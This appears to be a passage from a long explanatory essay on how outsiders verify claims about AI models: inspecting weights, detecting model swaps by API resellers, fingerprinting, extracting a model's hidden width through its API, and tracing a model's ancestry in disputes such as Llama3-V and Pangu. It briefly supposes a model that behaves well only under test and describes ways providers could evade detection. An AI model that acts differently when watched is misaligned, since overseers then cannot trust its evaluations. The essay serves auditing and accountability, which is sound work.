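Size and architecture are the easiest claims to check. The download is mainly large tables of numbers, plus a short settings file that lists details such as the number and width of the layers. Anyone can count the numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues found behind a supposed GPT-4o-mini, has about 7.6 billion in 28 layers. A developer could hardly misstate the architecture in the settings file, because the tables would no longer fit together and the model wouldn't run properly. But some settings are only declarations. For example, the file may give a maximum text length far beyond what the model handles well, and only a test will show this.

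Examiners can also run the model themselves, so the developer doesn't see their questions and can't change the model during testing. Examiners can fix the settings, repeat a question thousands of times, and record the score the model gives to every possible next word. Results may still differ slightly between laboratories, because processors round numbers differently. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because the largest open-weight models have around a trillion weights and need a server with several expensive processors. A small laboratory may have to rent a server or use a compressed copy of the model, which can behave differently.

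An examiner with a model's weights can sometimes refute a developer's claim not to have trained on a particular text, but can't confirm it, because the weights contain no list of the training data. If the model recites a long passage of an obscure book word for word, its training data almost certainly included that passage somewhere. The developer may have used the book even if the model can't recite it, since models retain most of their training text only loosely. Comparing the weights with those of other models can reveal more about the model's ancestry than about its training data.

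For a similar reason, an examiner cannot determine the training cost from the files. The computation in a training run depends on the size of the model and how much text the developer trained it on, and the files show only the size. They also don't show failed runs, abandoned experiments or what the developer paid for its processors.

A downloaded model can behave differently from the service that the developer sells. A hosted chatbot may also have filters that screen requests and replies, hidden instructions, and staff who close the accounts of people who misuse it, so the service may block a dangerous question that the bare model answers. A refusal from the bare model is mildly reassuring about the service, but the company may be running a newer version there. The service's filters don't apply when somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, so for these models the bare version's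 refusals matter most.

### Why weights can't be read like source code

Contag and colleagues had the machine instructions for Volkswagen's firmware, but not the source code, the form in which programmers write software. Machine instructions are tedious to read, but each one has a definite meaning. The researchers could follow the distance travelled through the code to the place where the firmware compared it with two curves, and from there to the switch that changed the engine's settings. Somebody had written that comparison as a rule, so it was in one place and they could point to it.

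An open-weight model comes with source code too, but the code is of little use for this purpose. The program that runs a language model can be a few hundred lines long, and it multiplies the input by one table of numbers after another. A model that behaved well only in tests would run on the same program as one that always behaved well, and the two would differ only in those numbers.

Training set those numbers by adjusting billions of them in small steps until the outputs improved. A single habit, such as refusing a certain kind of request, usually depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to unrelated behaviour. A condition such as "if this is a test" therefore need not correspond to any one place in the file.

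Researchers can find patterns of activity inside a model that accompany a particular topic or a refusal, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. This provides good evidence about the pattern they examined. But they have no way to list everything a model will do, so not finding a suspicious pattern is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

The people who extracted NeuralHash were in this position on a small scale. They held the complete network and found its weakness by feeding it images and looking at the codes it produced. Even the Molniya drone's readable code would not show which other objects its recognition network might mistake for a propane tank.

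## What can be learned about a model through its public interface?

Most customers never get access to a commercial model's weights, so they can learn about the model only from the API's replies and the few numbers sometimes returned with them.

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this on several open-weight models. The models usually named the right family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" was generally enough to make models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identify themselves as Llama.

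### Comparing two sets of answers

A better method is to compare the service's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. The answers will rarely match word for word, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Even when Cai and colleagues turned this randomness off and sent 100 questions to various commercial services, no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy of the same model. They attributed this to differences in processors and serving software. An examiner therefore has to compare how often each source gives each answer.

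*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a service's answers differ from those of a trusted copy of the model. The examiner sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each prompt, measures the distance between the two sets of answers, and calculates whether chance alone could explain it.

Their measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a rule, k, that scores how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are answers from the genuine model, and y and y′ are answers from the service, then

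MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how alike the answers are within each source, and the last measures how alike they are across the two. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the terms cancel.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The genuine model answers "apple" 80% of the time and "pear" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the service, and also 0.5 for one answer from each. The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the service also answered "apple" 80% of the time and "pear" 20%.

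In practice the examiner sees only samples. Suppose the genuine model answers "apple" eight times out of ten and the service five times out of ten. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the examiner can pool the 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten, recompute the distance, and repeat this many times. About 35% of random splits produce a distance at least as large, so 20 answers are far too few to support an accusation. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, almost no random split would produce such a distance.

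Real answers are dozens of words long, and two of them are seldom identical. Gao and colleagues therefore scored similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. They prompted the model with 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages for it to continue. They tried the test on models they had altered themselves by adding a watermark or by quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. With ten answers per prompt and a false positive rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four.

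Commercial services often return plain text without marking where each token begins. A version of the test that compares single characters works on such text but is less sensitive. Gao and colleagues used it to check for substitutes for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It always detected models from other developers, and it detected the larger Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time. It flagged the 8B model stored in 8-bit numbers only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag the genuine model.

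### Eleven endpoints out of 31

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (each a specific model offered by a specific company) from nine companies that sold access to Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. They lowered the false positive rate to 1% and accepted an endpoint as genuine if it matched the weights at either of two common levels of precision. Eleven endpoints still failed, whereas only about 0.3 false alarms would be expected if all 31 were genuine.

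All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed every test run on them, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed all of theirs. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The code is public and no audit cost more than a dollar, so a competitor who doubted the results could have repeated the tests.

The failures don't show that Perplexity was running a different model. For one prompt, about a book of interviews with horror-film veterans, the paper prints three continuations from each source. All three from Perplexity say the book was published by St. Martin's Press, New York, in 1988. Of the three from Meta's weights, two give different publishers and years, and the third gives neither. Perplexity's answers evidently varied less, which could happen if the service ran the genuine weights but ignored the customer's setting for randomness. But by the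 test's measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as Meta's was from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. For a researcher who needs to reproduce somebody's results, a difference that large may be as bad as being given a different model.

### Different answers from the same model

Providers often add hidden instructions to a customer's request, such as "You are a helpful assistant". These change the wording of the answers but not the model's weights. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions distort the results of identity tests. The researchers added one of three system messages to each of five small open-weight models and compared the results with those from the same model without a message, so any mismatch the tests reported was a false positive.

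| Test | Blank space | Short message | Long message | False alarms in 15 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues used a modified form of LLMmap, a fingerprinting method, on unofficial resellers. With Model Equality Testing, a single blank space made three honest services out of five look dishonest.

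Gao and colleagues designed their test to detect any change in a service's answers, and a system message changes them, so those ten alarms were in a sense correct. But they were not evidence that the model had been swapped.

AgentProv is meant to detect only swaps, so it ignores the wording. Many models now work as agents that call outside tools, such as a calendar or an email program. Wang and colleagues present a model with several tools that would do a job equally well, and record which one it picks. A model's picks follow stable patterns that come from its training. The test uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times with the tools in random order. It then compares how often each tool was picked, using a version of MMD in which two answers match only if they name the same tool. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and costs well under a dollar. The test told apart all 630 pairs of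 36 open-weight models and all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models.

The results are less clear in the real market, where outsiders don't know which endpoints are genuine. Wang and colleagues tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. AgentProv accepted seven as genuine, the rank-based test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. A less sensitive test would also accept more endpoints, so the higher count doesn't by itself show that AgentProv was right.

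Billing data offers some support. An API usually reports how many tokens it received, and if that number exceeds the tokens in the customer's text, the provider has probably added some. Five of the nine endpoints had such a surplus. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected only the one with the largest surplus, 25 tokens. But both text tests also flagged the Qwen3-8B endpoint, which had no surplus, although AgentProv did not. Compression or an ordinary difference in software could explain that.

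Models that split text in the same way produce the same token counts. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether these counts alone could show that two models belonged to the same family, using 24 pairs of endpoints, half of them set aside until the thresholds were fixed. Matching counts were good evidence that two services shared the same machinery for splitting and formatting text, but they failed as a standalone test of whether the models were from the same family.

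A reseller's service can also pass the fingerprint check and still perform worse than the developer's own. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, passed the check at all three resellers they examined, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% at each, compared with 84% through Google's own API. They suspect that the resellers had disabled or reduced the model's reasoning before it answers, which would save money without changing the fingerprint. Across the 24 offers, price did not predict how much accuracy fell, so customers could not have avoided the problem by paying more.

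### A random number between 1 and 100

Some fingerprinting methods need only a one-word answer from the model. When asked for a random number, language models favor certain numbers more strongly than people do, and the favored numbers differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times each for a number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

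Bruckner put ten such questions (a colour, a city, a coin flip and so on) to 165 models in four languages. The census took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. The distance between two models is the average difference between their answer distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

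To turn this into a test, the examiner has to choose a distance beyond which a service counts as an impostor. When the distance was set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%.

Those figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the genuine cases compared two halves of one collection of answers, whereas a real examiner compares a suspect service with a reference from another source. When Bruckner did that, the chance that a random impostor looked more distant from the reference than a random genuine service fell from 97% to 88%. The method also does not cover models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, because they produce their first visible word through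 a different process.

Among 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, ten differed by more than Bruckner's cutoff, the distance that only the most similar 5% of different-model pairs fall below. A pair just beyond the cutoff would still be unusually close for two different models, so exceeding it doesn't justify the paper's description of these ten pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are. The description does fit the worst case, Llama 3.2 3B as served by Cloudflare and Parasail, where the difference was 0.72, well above the 0.46 typical of unrelated models.

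Bruckner's most awkward finding for a developer is that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, answers much like an open-weight Qwen3 model. The distance between their answers was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Writer might have built Palmyra on Qwen, or something in the serving chain might have sent the requests to the wrong model. Bruckner presents the match as a statistical fact, not an accusation, and released the raw responses so that Writer or anyone else can contest it.

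Closeness in this kind of test can mislead. Nvidia's Nemotron Super, which Nvidia documents as a descendant of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to some Qwen models than to any Llama. But the nearest Qwen was 0.30 away, more than twice Palmyra's distance. A match as close as Palmyra's would be much harder to explain as coincidence, though showing what a model was made from also requires other evidence.

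### Providers that expect a test

In the cases discussed so far, the providers did not try to deceive the examiner. Cai and colleagues studied what happens when providers do, and their conclusions are much more pessimistic.

Several methods fail to detect when a model has been quantized, or compressed by storing its numbers at lower precision. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantized versions, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. Scores on standard tests didn't reliably reveal quantization either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantized, and the quantized version scored higher on a set of hard science questions.

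A provider can also send some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. When a compressed model handled a fifth of the requests, the power of Model Equality Testing to detect the substitution fell to about 5%, no better than raising alarms at random.

AgentProv has the same weakness, at least for swaps between closely related models. Wang and colleagues simulated a service that sold GPT-5.4 but used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for part of its traffic. The test detected the substitution when the service used the genuine model for 30% of requests, but not at 40%. They argue that this limits the benefit of cheating, since the provider still has to pay for the real model much of the time. This seems to understate the problem, because a provider that can swap 60% of its requests undetected keeps more than half the profit of swapping them all.

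Imitation was harder than mixing. Telling the smaller model to copy the larger one's habits didn't fool AgentProv, even with examples to follow. Wang and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on the tool choices of a bigger one, and it passed in the situations it had trained on but not in new ones. An examiner should therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly. Bruckner relies on a similar defence, that anyone can reword "name a random colour" in endless ways, but had not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording.

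Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each candidate token. Cai and colleagues rate these as the strongest evidence available from software, sensitive enough to reveal compression or a minor version change. But the examiner needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can stop returning log probabilities.

Their preferred remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects the code and data inside from the machine's own operator. The hardware can then confirm which model it is running. On an Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once, this protection reduced the total output of a small Llama model by less than 3%, though each customer waited 16% longer for the first word. Those slowdowns are tolerable, but the provider has to install the system and agree to be checked, and somebody has to publish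 a trustworthy hash of the genuine weights for comparison. Customers also have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. It is a good way for an honest company to prove its claims, but an outside examiner can't force a dishonest one to use it.

### Changes that nobody announced

Because services change, an examiner would ideally repeat the test often, but running a full one every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect changes. The examiner sends a single letter, "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities that come with it. These vary from request to request because they depend partly on the hardware and on other customers' requests at that moment, so the examiner compares averages over time and shuffles the samples, much as in the fruit example.

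The method could detect a single step of further training in models that Chauvin and colleagues had altered themselves. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, even though the published weights of those models don't change. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 may be false alarms, although the researchers counted only very large jumps. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new software. An examiner can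 use it to decide when to run a more expensive test and to notice when an old set of reference answers is probably out of date.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though its own API still allowed them.

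### Reading a model's dimensions from its answers

In March 2024 two groups showed that outsiders could use log probabilities to measure part of a closed model's internal design. This is partly why log probabilities have become scarce.

A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and it gives a rough idea of the model's size. An early Llama model might compute 32,000 scores from a list of only 4,096 numbers. However many sets of scores an examiner collects from that model, at most 4,096 of them are independent, and every other set is a weighted sum of those. An examiner can therefore find a model's width by collecting sets of scores until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets.

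Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, checked this on six open models. For five of them, the measured width was within one of the correct figure. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but came out at 757 because it uses only 757 dimensions in practice. The researchers then found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older OpenAI models, and recovered the whole of W for both, up to a mathematical ambiguity, for under $20. OpenAI had approved the work and helped confirm that the method worked, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

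In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650 without OpenAI's help. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measurement up. Most known models of that width had around 7 billion weights, so they suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many at a time. The measurement is a reliable upper limit on the width, but the 7 billion figure also depends on the guesses that the width is 4,096 and that GPT-3.5 Turbo resembles other models of that width.

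OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, making the method harder or more expensive to use. Finlayson and colleagues had hoped that providers would leave the access open, because it also helped customers. Each model's scores occupy their own region of the space of possible scores, and that region depends on W. Adding a hidden instruction changes the scores but not the region, while swapping the model changes both. The text tests in Wang and colleagues' experiment often missed this distinction, so the new restrictions protected the companies' designs but made it harder for anyone to check what they sell.

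Major commercial providers have been withdrawing access to log probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025 only OpenAI still offered it, and only for a handful of models. This is slightly overstated, since Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from every xAI model available on OpenRouter.

The restrictions have made measurement less accurate and far more expensive, but still possible. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that reveals the log probability of only the token it produced. Across 32 open-weight models, their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights. For models above 3 billion weights,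 the average error was about 53%, even when they already had an accurate width. For models with billions of weights, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues spent $20.

An examiner can estimate a model's minimum size from what it has memorised, even where the API returns only text. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and counted how often they produced the right next word. Practically every developer trains on these texts, and larger models memorise them better. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open-weight models of known size, then estimated minimum sizes for 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Nikolić also tested the method on 16 open models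 of a different design, and none was smaller than its estimated minimum.

The method assumes that size is the main factor in how well a model can reproduce such texts, and that the developer isn't trying to disguise the model's size. A small model trained on *Alice* unusually often could look bigger than it is. If a developer trained its model not to recite books, the estimate would be too low but still valid as a minimum. An examiner could therefore use such an estimate to challenge a claim that a model is small, but not a claim that it is large.

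## Can outsiders show what a model was made from?

Writer's Palmyra X5 answers much like Alibaba's Qwen3. Writer might have started from Qwen's weights, trained its own model on Qwen's answers, or used much the same text as Alibaba. Each would leave different evidence. Copied weights remain similar to the originals even after a lot of further training. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, leaves no such similarity, and the best record of it is usually in the logs of the company that runs the stronger model. Training on a particular text sometimes leaves a model able to reproduce it, but more often leaves nothing an outsider can recognise.

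### Testing whether two models share weights

A developer begins by filling a model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. Traces of those starting numbers survive even very long training, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used them to test whether two models are independent. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is meant to rule out, is that the two models started from separately drawn random numbers. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on exactly the same text or one was distilled from the other.

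The test relies on the fact that the order of the hidden units within each layer of a neural network doesn't matter. A layer contains thousands of these units, and if a developer shuffled them along with their connections, the model would give the same answers. So the fifth unit in one model has no particular reason to resemble the fifth unit in an unrelated model. Zhu and colleagues pair every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once. If one model came from the other, the pairing matches first with first, second with second, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing looks like a random shuffle. Even with only ten units, a random shuffle would produce the original order about once in 3.6 million tries.

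The test converts the pairing into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis were true. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 got extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. It correctly found no relation between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data starting from different random numbers.

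Comparing outputs worked less well. Code Llama is derived from Llama 2, but by the measure Zhu and colleagues used, its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of two models that shared no weights with Llama 2.

Shuffling the units of a copied model would defeat this version of the test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another. It infers the shuffle separately from two parts of each layer that must be shuffled the same way. If the two results agree, the models are related. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread about as evenly as genuine p-values would be. It can also compare models of different designs. For example, it identified which layers Meta had cut down in Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

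Even with a tiny p-value, the examiner needs release dates or a developer's records to tell which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five methods on one collection of models, allowing each to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. The weakest method detected 37% of related pairs, and the best, which was their own, detected all of them. They also tested whether adding random noise to copied models would hide the relationship. When the noise was as large as the weights, their method still recognised the models, even though the models did little better than guessing on a general-knowledge test. Someone who tried to hide copying this way would therefore ruin the model first. For one pair, Zhang and Goldstein report a p-value of 10 to the power of −20,806,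 but a real investigation would be less certain because the p-value doesn't account for human errors such as comparing the wrong file.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026), however, argues that earlier approaches often fail to tell models apart when used to work out how they are related. Newer fingerprints draw on different parts of a model. *AttnDiff* (2026) bases one on attention, the way a model relates the parts of its input, while *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) takes one from the stored weights without running the model.

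Until recently, each investigation needed a skilled person with a couple of days to spare. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a public tool that checks a model against 37 known base models in about two minutes. For a typical small model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts nearly three million repositories, and more than 60% of its models name no parent. In a trial on 15 real models, the tool found all 13 documented relationships and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. This is encouraging, but no errors in 107 comparisons is still compatible with a false positive rate of almost 3%.

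The tool can also work out what went into a merge, a model made by averaging the weights of other models. If a merge is 70% one parent and 30% another, any sample of its weights will be roughly the same mixture, so the tool can calculate the proportions from a sample. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the stated proportions.

### Inferring descent from answers

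Without the weights, an examiner has to infer from the models' outputs whether one was derived from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same prompts to a suspected child model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compare only the next token each produces. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation because nearly every model would complete them the same way.

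Their null hypothesis is that the child agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with a control model. The test has to reject this for every control. Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, the child agrees with the suspected parent 600 times and with the closest control 450 times. The difference, 0.15, is about 6.7 times its standard error:

0.15 / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 1,000) ≈ 6.7

Chance would almost never produce that. If the figures were 460 and 450, chance would produce a gap of at least 10 about a third of the time.

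Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real links (its recall). Adding prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because with more prompts the test can detect fainter similarities, which more often have some cause other than descent.

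The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four controls, picked at random from a varied collection, precision fell below 10%. Two medical models may agree with each other far more than either agrees with a general chatbot, so an examiner who used only chatbots as controls could easily mistake similarity due to subject for evidence of a shared parent model.

Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that two models are unusually similar. The examiner still has to argue that the most likely reason is that one descends from the other. With a weight match, the examiner has much less to argue, because neither similar data nor distillation would put thousands of hidden units in the same order.

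*Stemma* (2026) describes another test for suspect models that return only text. The test assumes that the provider does not detect the test questions or alter its answers to them. This is reasonable when an ordinary customer is checking a supplier, but not when a company is trying to hide a copied model.

### Ten related pairs in a thousand

False alarms are as much of a problem for tests of ancestry as for tests of resellers. If 10 out of 1,000 pairs of models are related, a test that detects 90% of related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs will flag 9 related pairs and about 10 unrelated ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

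The high precision that Nikolić and colleagues report doesn't contradict this. In their larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another, so there were few models that the test could wrongly flag as derived. In a collection with fewer derived models, the same test would have lower precision.

Searching for an unknown parent model raises the risk of a false match. If an examiner compares a new model with 37 candidates, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 31%, assuming the errors are independent.

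A stricter threshold solves most of this problem for weight tests. Related pairs usually score so far beyond unrelated ones that an examiner can require a p-value below one in a billion and still catch nearly all the related pairs. Tests on answers have no such gap, so a stricter threshold would miss many real relatives. An examiner could instead retest every flagged pair with a different method. If the second method had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about eight true accusations and only 0.1 false ones would remain. But two methods that both compare answers would probably make many of the same mistakes.

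Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool could make. The tool gives no verdict when the evidence is middling, and even a strong match produces only a statement that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from the other model. That seems the right policy for a tool that anyone can use on anyone else's work.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In May 2024, Stanford undergraduates Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. They claimed they could train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V for only $500, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

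In a public post on Hugging Face, a user called pzc163 accused the Llama3-V project of theft. The user pointed out that its code matched that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, except for formatting and renamed variables. Llama3-V's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also contained special symbols that the MiniCPM team had added. According to pzc163, the Llama3-V developers replied that they had taken the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM release, but the file in that release was different.

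Anyone can reuse published code, so this did not prove that the weights were copies. The MiniCPM team had better evidence. It had trained its model to read characters on Chinese bamboo slips more than 2,000 years old, using images it had labelled itself and never published. On 1,000 such images, Llama3-V gave the same answer as MiniCPM 87% of the time. No other pair of models in the comparison agreed on any of them. MiniCPM misread 194 images and Llama3-V misread 236, and 182 of the errors overlapped.

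An independent team could hardly have trained a model to read characters it had no labelled pictures of, let alone to misread the same ones as MiniCPM. The test is weaker because the accusers ran it on their own private images, but they also posted a copy of Llama3-V's weights for others to examine. They found that these weights ran on MiniCPM's own code after they renamed the parameters.

Garg and Sharma admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They apologised, withdrew the model, and said that Aljadery had written the code and that they had promoted it without knowing about the earlier work. Their statement and the bamboo test together leave little doubt that the model came from MiniCPM, though the statement doesn't settle who knew what.

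### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community posted an analysis, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), on the code-sharing site GitHub. The analysis accused Huawei of building Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means expanding an existing model into a larger one and training it further.

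The researchers measured the spread of the numbers in each layer's attention matrices, the tables of weights that a model uses to relate each token to the others. This gave a curve from the model's first layer to its last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean the same shape. Most other pairs among 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, the researchers examined a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that it had kept much of the smaller model's pattern.

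Huawei's AI laboratory replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it had developed the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei said that it had used open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the notice but not the correlation, because a developer can borrow code without borrowing weights.

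The correlation of 0.927 is suggestive, but less conclusive than it may seem. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers often have similar values, so two curves can resemble each other by chance more easily than two lists of unrelated numbers. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. However, the method has since done well in tests, detecting 99% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1% in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison.

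The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the calculations during the dispute. But Huawei had published the weights, so anyone with a copy can apply a stronger test. Pangu's different tokenizer does not necessarily prevent this. Zhang and Goldstein discarded a small Qwen model's table of token weights and retrained the model with another company's tokenizer. After about 3 billion tokens of retraining, they could again identify the model's origin with their method.

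A February 2026 version of their paper still lists Pangu among models of "unclear origin". Huawei could strengthen its case by releasing saved copies of the model from the start of training, which would show whether it began with random numbers. The dispute remains unsettled without such records or an agreed independent test.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that the references to Kimi that revealed the origin of Cursor's Composer 2 included a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5" and "rl", which probably stands for reinforcement learning. Yulun Du, head of pretraining at Moonshot, then said his team had tested Composer's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. He said Composer was "almost certainly" a further-trained version of Moonshot's model, and asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees.

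Together, the identifier and the tokenizer were strong evidence of the model's ancestry, which Cursor confirmed. Neither clue was conclusive by itself, because an identifier can be wrong or out of date and any developer can adopt a published tokenizer.

Du was right about the model but apparently wrong about the licence. In a post that Willison reproduced, Moonshot described an authorised partnership that gave Cursor access to Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI. No test of a model could have revealed that contract.

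### What distillation leaves behind

The test collection for *AttnDiff* includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by taking a Qwen model's weights and training them further on answers from its own R1. A weight test would detect the link to Qwen but not the one to R1. If DeepSeek had started from random weights instead, the test would have found no parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe distillation, which is training on another model's answers, as invisible to weight forensics "by construction".

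Outsiders can look for the stronger model's habits in the other model's answers, such as favourite phrases, refusals in the same words, or unusual mistakes. The other model may also introduce itself as ChatGPT. But a lot of ChatGPT's writing is online, so a model can pick up these habits just by being trained on web pages. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research in which models of different origins gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Shared habits are therefore weak evidence of deliberate distillation unless they are very unusual, such as the same misreadings of unpublished bamboo slips.

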